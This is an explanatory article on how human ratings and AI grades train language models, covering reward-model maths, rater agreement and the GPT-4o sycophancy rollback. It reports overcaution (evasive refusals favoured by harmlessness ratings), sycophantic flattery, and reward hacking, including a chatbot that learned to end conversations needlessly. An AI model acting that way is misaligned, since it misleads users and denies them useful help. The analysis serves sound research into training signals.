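# Human ratings and AI grades as training signals: how reliably they track what developers want

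## How do ratings and grades steer an AI system?

Developers first train a large language model, a program that continues text, to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, so developers train it further to make it an assistant. They want its answers to be helpful, true and safe, but nobody can write those qualities down as a formula for a computer to maximise. Developers therefore use ratings as a substitute. People or a second AI system compare or score the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer that did well more likely. When people are the judges, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

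The intended goal is what the developer wants the system to do, even if no one has written it down. The training signal is the score or comparison used to train the system. It is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the goal. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that turns prompts into answers.

Researchers developed RLHF in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summaries. OpenAI's InstructGPT models established the standard method in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous. Preference training is now one part of a longer process. Nathan Lambert's textbook, The RLHF Book, places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Ratings and grades matter most for tasks that a program can't check.

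### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user who takes ibuprofen for back pain has just started lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and asks whether it is fine to keep taking both. The model produces two answers. Answer A warns that regular ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and that the two together can strain the kidneys. It tells the user to check with a doctor or pharmacist first. Answer B is longer and warmer. It says the two drugs are safe together, mentions paracetamol as another option for the pain, and suggests asking a pharmacist any further questions. Answer A is better because B gets the central fact wrong.

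A rater (a person who scores or compares answers) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The dataset records the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not the rater's reasons or whether the choice was close.

Raters cannot read every answer that training will produce, so developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices. This reward model is usually a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which is an efficient way to gather comparisons because nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs.

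To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices raters made as probable as possible.

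The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding a hundred points to every score would change no prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt. The formula also treats all raters as if they shared one underlying scale of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, points out that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores.

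The third step trains the policy to score well, with a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities it gives to the possible answers to prompt $x$. Prompts come from a collection $\rho$. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs are averages, the outer one over prompts and the inner one over the answers that the policy gives. So the first term is the average score. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy:

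$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the policy and the old model agree exactly, and it grows as the policy favours answers the old model would rarely have given. The number $\tau$ sets how strongly training penalises the policy for moving away from the old model. Developers include this penalty because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer, and its scores are less trustworthy on others.

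The best possible policy under this objective multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the old model gave A and B with equal probability, and A's score is one point higher. With $\tau = 1$, the trained policy gives A about 2.7 times as often as B. With $\tau = 0.1$, it gives A about 22,000 times as often. If the reward model wrongly scores B one point higher, the policy favours B by the same factors. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that errors that look minor when the reward model learns can grow large once a policy trains against it. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, uses the same relation to train the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

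Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n, the policy generates $n$ answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. Generating more answers raises the chance of getting a very good one, but also the chance of getting one that the reward model badly overrates. If the reward model badly overrates 1% of answers, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and the selection step will tend to pick it.

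### When an AI system does the grading

Human comparisons are slow and expensive. In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert estimates that each piece of human preference data costs one to ten dollars or more, while a comparison by an AI system costs less than a cent. He reports that AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked, although leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. An AI grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, can replace the human rater in two ways.

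An AI grader can compare two replies. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic gave a language model a conversation, two candidate replies labelled (A) and (B), and a written principle for choosing between them, such as preferring the less harmful reply. The probabilities the model assigned to (A) and (B), for example 80% and 20%, became the label for that pair. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, which made the resulting reward model more robust than using a single principle did. They produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

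The form of the question can strongly affect a grader's labels. When the researchers had the grader reason in writing before it chose, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, because it had already picked a response in its reasoning. Training on these labels led to more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by limiting every label to between 40% and 60%.

The other way is to mark an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria much like an examiner's marking scheme. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for questions in medicine and science. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer, and an AI grader decided for each criterion whether an answer met it. The score is a weighted average:

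$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

There are $k$ criteria. The weight of criterion $j$ is $w_j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ equals 1 if answer $y$ meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A short rubric for the ibuprofen question, with those weights, might look like this:

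| Criterion | Weight | Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about the risk of combining the two drugs | 1.0 | 1 |
| Refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | 1 |
| Names another painkiller | 0.3 | 0 |

Answer A scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.0 = 0.85. Answer B, which calls the combination safe, misses the essential criterion but meets the other two, so it scores 0.5. That is high for an answer that could hurt somebody. The problem comes from adding up the criteria, although each is sensible on its own.

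Rubrics can also list faults. Gunjal and colleagues phrase these positively, as in "avoids misinformation", with a weight of 0.9. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which a fault has a negative weight, and an answer that avoids it earns the weight's absolute value. Some developers give the grader the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark instead of summing the scores for each item. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall this way, though the resulting score is harder to break down.

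### From the intended goal to the trained behaviour

Between what a developer wants and what the trained model does lie five substitutions, and an error can enter at each.

Raters follow their instructions, which may not fully capture what developers want. In a project before *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic asked workers to pick the more harmless of two replies. Saying "I can't answer that" is harmless, and *Constitutional AI* concludes that the instruction probably produced a good deal of data favouring evasion. Sometimes developers know about this gap and accept it. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because those were what the researchers really cared about.

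Next, a rater's considered judgement, the view they would reach after reading carefully, serves as a proxy for applying the instructions correctly. The main weakness of this proxy is that raters may lack the knowledge they need. A conscientious rater who doesn't know that ibuprofen and lisinopril interact can follow an instruction to prefer accurate answers and still choose B.

Training uses the recorded rating in place of the rater's considered judgement. People rate quickly, for pay, one item after another, so someone who would prefer response A on a second reading may choose B because it looks more thorough.

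Once a reward model has been trained on ratings, its score is used in their place. The model can predict its training data well by relying on features that merely correlate with quality. Gunjal and colleagues list answer length, formatting quirks and the biases of particular raters among the features that reward models tend to pick up. If the careful answers in the data also happened to be long, length itself may raise the score.

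Finally, the behaviour that training produces is a proxy for the high-scoring behaviour the developer had in mind. Training shifts the model towards whatever scores well, which can include answers unlike any the raters saw. When scores rise without the quality the signal was meant to reward, researchers call this reward hacking.

Using an AI grader changes the steps in this chain but removes few of them. A principle or rubric replaces the instructions, and the grader's output replaces both the rater's judgement and the recorded rating. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as training towards one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

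Developers often report how well a reward model predicts ratings it was not trained on. This measures only how well the model's scores match the ratings, not whether the ratings reflect what developers want. If raters systematically overlook drug interactions, the scores of a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly won't account for those interactions either.

### Reliability and validity

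Reliability, in the narrow sense, is how far repeated measurements agree, and validity is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable but not valid. A second scale, whose readings scatter a kilo or two either side of the true weight, is less reliable, but averaging many of its readings gives about the right weight, while averaging doesn't correct the first scale's error.

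Lambert repeats a piece of folklore from early debates about AI feedback, which holds that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. This probably understates the bias in human ratings, since errors that raters share don't average out either. But it does explain why a grader's consistency doesn't show that its verdicts are right.

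The scale's constant error of two kilos is less harmful than the errors in most training signals, because it leaves the order of any two people unchanged. Similarly, a reward model that overrated every answer by the same amount would do no harm, since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores. Errors are harmful when they vary from answer to answer. A reward model that overrates answers with a confident tone is more like a scale that adds two kilos only to people in smart clothes.

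When the same pool of raters trains and evaluates a model, a good result shows that the model has fitted their ratings, but not that the ratings captured what the developers wanted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first papers to apply training on human ratings to text, called this kind of evaluation perilous. The researchers had reason to doubt the ratings, since they agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where random guessing would have given 25%. Some of that disagreement was noise, because many of the answers were very similar.

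A training signal can match the intended goal on the answers a model gives before it is trained against that signal, but not on the answers it gives after training. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model learns from one distribution of answers, while the policy trained against it produces another, with more of the answers that were rare or missing in the original data. The reward model's average error can be small on the old answers even if its error is large on the new answers that score highest.

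## How consistently do people rate, and do their ratings express settled preferences?

Reward models learn from ratings, so it matters how consistent those ratings are. Researchers check this by comparing two people's ratings of the same answers, or one person's ratings of them on two occasions.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Some matches happen by luck, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

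$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of two-way choices, about as often as the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other. If each picks the left-hand answer half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46. If each picks it 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.16. As *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes, kappa can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high, for example when one model wins most of the comparisons. Weighted kappa, a variant for graded scales, counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Fleiss'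 kappa handles more than two raters.

How often are raters right if they agree 73% of the time? Assume that every pair has a correct answer, that each rater finds it with probability $q$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.84$$

A majority of three such raters is right with probability $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$, or about 93%. (The equation has a second solution, $q \approx 0.16$, because people who are usually wrong agree just as often as people who are usually right.)

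This result depends on raters making errors independently. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs most raters share a false belief, such as that ibuprofen and lisinopril are safe together, so that each rater is right only 16% of the time on those pairs and 84% of the time on the rest. Any two raters still agree on 73% of pairs, but each is right only 70% of the time overall, and a majority of three only 76%. Even with a thousand raters per pair, the majority would be right no more than 80% of the time. The agreement rate is the same whether errors are independent or shared, so a developer can't use it to tell which is true.

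### How often raters agree

In the 2019 experiments on text, researchers and their hired raters agreed less than half the time when choosing among four answers. Agreement was higher in later comparisons between two answers. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs and compares this with a range of 60% to 75%. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people relabeled a verified dataset, and their labels matched the original ones 76% to 81% of the time, depending on the kind of task.

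Kappa figures vary far more. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected more than 40,000 comparisons, for which degree holders rated answers to science questions and software engineers rated code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, re-examined every rating in two datasets of everyday requests, including those that dataset builders usually discard. In two papers on sensitive conversations, raters compared dialogues about dementia care (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 2026) and two experts scored emotional support (*What Users Cannot See*, 2026).

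| Task | Source | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| General requests, science and code | Wang and colleagues | 0.89 to 0.90 (weighted, after filtering) |
| Requests in 13 languages | Wang and colleagues | 0.86 (weighted, after filtering) |
| Everyday requests, HelpSteer2 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.39 (weighted, all ratings) |
| Everyday requests, MultiPref | Zhang and colleagues | 0.27 (weighted, all ratings) |
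| Dementia-care dialogue | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 0.52 (Fleiss) |
| Emotional support: soothing, reframing, endorsing | *What Users Cannot See* | 0.80, 0.69, 0.40 (weighted) |

Filtering probably explains much of the gap between the top rows and the HelpSteer2 and MultiPref rows. Wang and colleagues gathered three to five ratings per pair, kept the three closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. Agreement in an earlier dataset from the same series reached 0.88 after similar filtering. Agreement in HelpSteer2 was 0.39 when all ratings were kept, although its raters scored each answer separately instead of comparing the two.

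Expertise doesn't always make ratings more consistent. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the specialists rating science and code agreed with each other no more than the people rating general requests did, though filtering may hide a difference. In a different task, sorting texts into categories, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers agreed with the researchers' human coders less than those coders agreed with each other.

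What raters are asked to judge seems to matter more. Two experts largely agreed on whether a reply was soothing but often disagreed on whether it endorsed what the user had said. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), where people labelled hate speech in German, pairs of raters agreed 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics and over 90% on clear-cut ones.

### Do people agree with themselves?

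Test-retest agreement is how often a person gives the same verdict on the same item later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is too small to be sure of that difference, but it is consistent with close calls being less stable.

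People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were. When they saw the same pairs again, they gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning.

On average, two people can't agree with each other more often than they repeat their own choices. If a person repeats their own choice only 68% of the time, agreement of around 70% between people is close to the maximum, and much of the apparent disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent.

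People's general wishes seem more stable than their individual judgments. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had described two years earlier how they wanted AI to behave. Shown their old statements, 92% said these still reflected their preferences, although agreeing with one's own words is an easy test. The same people then rated and ranked four chatbots. They gave the highest rating and first place to the same chatbot in only 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

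### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Careless errors average out across enough raters if they are random, and developers can catch the most careless raters by including questions with obvious answers.

Raters sometimes disagree because a prompt is ambiguous. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt. Both are sensible readings of the request, so the vote between them measures how raters understood it. Clearer prompts and instructions would help, while adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of the split.

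Raters can also disagree because they want different things, even when they understand the task. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of answers on which raters clearly disagreed, allowing for several causes per disagreement. Length and detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Much of this disagreement is a matter of taste, but some of it involves values, such as whether the model should refuse a request.

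In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated and more liberal people gave lower ones. These systematic differences aren't simple noise, but personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the requests explained 27%.

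The causes of disagreement also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, points out that ambiguous language can lead people from different groups to read the same text in systematically different ways. A developer who sees only a split vote can't tell whether to replace the raters, rewrite the instructions or accept that people differ.

### What averaging loses

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the brief answer. If the old model gave the two answers equally often and the penalty $\tau$ from the previous section is 1, the trained policy gives the brief answer 60% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, it does so 98% of the time, and the 40% who want detail almost never get it.

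The same split would appear if everyone found the two answers nearly equal and chose almost at random. In that case nobody loses much when the policy settles on one. A developer who has discarded the record of who made each choice can't tell the two cases apart. The recorded choices also don't show how much each group cares, so a mild preference among many people can outweigh a serious need among a few.

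Reward models do poorly at registering disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues found that standard ones scored two answers about as far apart when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual rating instead of the majority verdict. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs on which they agreed.

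How much users lose is less clear. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers won a majority, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. The paper's opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But the raters accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would produce two or more majority-approved answers on about 80% of prompts. The result therefore shows that several answers are often good enough, but not that each serves a different group.

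Kirk and colleagues tested how much is lost by pooling people's ratings. They trained one model on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also adapted to each individual, then had the same people compare the two blind. People chose the personalised model's first reply in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, with two other models sharing the rest. After longer conversations, the personalised model scored only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. For these users and topics, people's shared preferences mattered far more than their differences.

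That comparison can't reveal preferences that raters had no chance to express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned so consistently towards secular and individualist values that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. A grieving user, for example, might want a reply that draws on their faith. If none of the candidate answers does so, raters can't choose one, and combining their votes more carefully won't recover that preference.

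### Ratings without a preference behind them

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no preferences to report. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question at different times. Answers from people who have no real opinion but reply anyway are known as non-attitudes.

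Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from no signal (non-attitudes) to strong signal (genuine preferences, though these too may be unsettled). Constructed preferences, which raters form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, fall in between. They treat measurement artefacts, where the rater misreads the task or the answer, as a separate failure.

Researchers have proposed four tests of whether ratings express genuine preferences: repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, swapping the order of the answers, and comparing ratings across items that involve the same value. A rater with a genuine preference should be consistent on all four. The tests would not detect that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean comforting, because each rater is consistent.

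They applied some of these tests to two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people rated chatbot answers on a scale recorded as 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.

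These 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Some of the swings may also reflect which answers were being compared. PRISM participants rated the opening answers of up to four models side by side, so they might give a greeting 100 next to worse replies and 50 next to better ones. Swings of this kind would matter less for training, since reward models learn from differences between answers to the same prompt.

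The second dataset, PluriHarms, included three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent despite their different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. This suggests that hard or technical questions cause much of the inconsistency, because someone who doesn't know, for example, what boron does in a reactor has to guess from the wording.

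### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. Then they split the raters at the median of this ratio, repeatedly drew five people per prompt, and labeled a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

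The published percentage looks too high. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 changed labels when they keep only the more consistent raters, and 11 when they keep only the less consistent ones. The published percentage seems to add the two counts, since 28 of 150 prompts is about 19%, almost exactly the number reported. Removing inconsistent raters seems to change only the 17 labels, or 11%. Some of those would probably change if any half of the raters were removed, since many of the prompts are borderline by design.

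The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms so that requests on similar subjects range from harmless to dangerous. A careful rater might give five requests about child safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while a rater who reacts only to the subject might give all five 80. The careful rater would have the higher ratio and so count as less consistent.

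This could also explain why the more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards leniency, but people who judge each request on its details may simply find more of them harmless. If so, the filter removes some people's real views along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predict the ratio, so the filter would not single out an obvious demographic group, but it would still shift the labels towards the views of people who see more harm.

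Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice someone makes 75% of the time can be a weak preference worth training on, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering by their measure improves reward models. Their broader case still holds, because people do sometimes give very different scores to the same answer, and most datasets contain no repeated items that would reveal it. They estimate that showing raters 5% of items a second time would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could then give less weight to judgements that raters don't reproduce, and check whether those come from careless raters or hard questions before removing anyone.

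### Why high agreement does not show validity

Agreement is useful evidence when raters know enough to judge. In the German hate-speech project, an independent expert matched the crowd's majority on 88% of items, and on 96% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Unanimity would be much weaker evidence on the ibuprofen question, where raters who have never heard of the interaction could all choose Answer B and make the same choice a week later. Raters can also share tastes that developers don't want to reward, such as a liking for flattery.

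Developers can raise agreement while making the signal worse. If the instructions told raters always to pick the longer answer, kappa would approach 1 and the ratings would measure length. Discarding the pairs that people disagree about can do the same to a lesser degree, by leaving a dataset of easy questions. A developer needs a judgement from outside the group, such as a pharmacist's, to find an error that all the raters share.

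## When do people approve of answers that developers did not want?

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct an error that most raters share, and training on those ratings can increase the error. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model's answers had become too flattering and agreeable.

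### The GPT-4o update

The update reached ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means affirming what a user believes or wants even when it conflicts with the facts or good judgement.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been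 limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an answer that corrects the user 1 point above one that agrees, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the correcting answer wins by 0.5 points. If the two signals have equal weight, the agreeing answer wins by 0.25. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

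OpenAI's checks before launch gave conflicting results. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later said this was the wrong call.

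The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied on the same kind of feedback as training, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well in it. The testers' unease was vaguer, but they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles for how it should behave.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

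OpenAI's account is stronger evidence about its review process than about what caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. It called its explanation an early assessment.

### What a thumbs-up measures

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives a more detailed account of what goes wrong with this kind of feedback. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main training signal was a reward model that learned from trained annotators' comparisons. Meta also built models that predicted how users would react to a reply, such as whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

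In a small study, scores from models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation correlated highly with scores from the annotator-based reward model. The models ranked versions similarly, and the predictive models' scores rose from version 7 to version 12. Nie and colleagues still concluded that the predictive models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because users' reactions depend on many things besides the quality of the latest reply.

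Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but give one to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these clicks favours long answers over questions. If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with "my blood pressure pills", the best reply may be to ask which pills they take, but that reply would get little reward.

Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. The prediction model therefore learns to reward flattery and goodbyes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an example from a production test. The researchers trained chatbots to attract "Love" reactions, giving that goal no, moderate or heavy weight, and tested each version on at least a million prompts. More weight brought more Love reactions, but the version with the heaviest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

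The mix of positive and negative reactions also varies with what people are doing, for example between romantic role-play and generating images. A model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the activity and ignoring how good the reply is. Such a model is little help in judging which reply is better. The activity's effect on the score would be harmless if it were the same for every reply to a prompt, but it could reward replies that steer the chat towards a more popular activity.

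Finally, the prediction models relied too much on the mood of earlier messages. Someone who is already enjoying a conversation may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply, and someone who is annoyed may not give one to a good reply.

Nie and colleagues don't report how large each of these biases is. They do report one failure, although it involved their annotator-based reward models. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. It won only 43.7% of the time according to a second reward model, trained on internal conversations. In a seven-day A/B test, the number of people engaging with the characters hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

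They still use predicted user reactions, but only as an additional score for choosing among candidate replies, and the best replies become training examples. This limits how far the model can move towards whatever the predictions overrate. However, the project's goal was engagement, and even the trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. Success by that measure doesn't show that the characters were honest or good for the people who talked to them.

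### How a slight preference for agreement grows

An early explanation for sycophancy was that raters reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 23 features to describe pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, then estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though people also preferred truthful answers.

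Whether training then makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on how these two preferences combine. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. As the first section explained, the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its score and $\tau$ the strength of the KL penalty. If the old model endorsed the belief with probability $p$, the new model does so with probability

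$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the old model's endorsing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over the others. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$.

Suppose the old model endorses the user's false belief 30% of the time, and raters choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that all endorsing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, the Bradley-Terry model gives a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With $\tau = 1$, the trained model endorses the belief 34% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, it does so 76% of the time, and with $\tau = 0.05$, the raters' slight preference is enough to raise the rate to 96%.

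The formula also shows that this will not happen if the old model almost never endorses the false belief, because $p$ is then close to zero and training has little to amplify. A model that reliably states the facts whatever the user says is therefore much safer to train on imperfect ratings.

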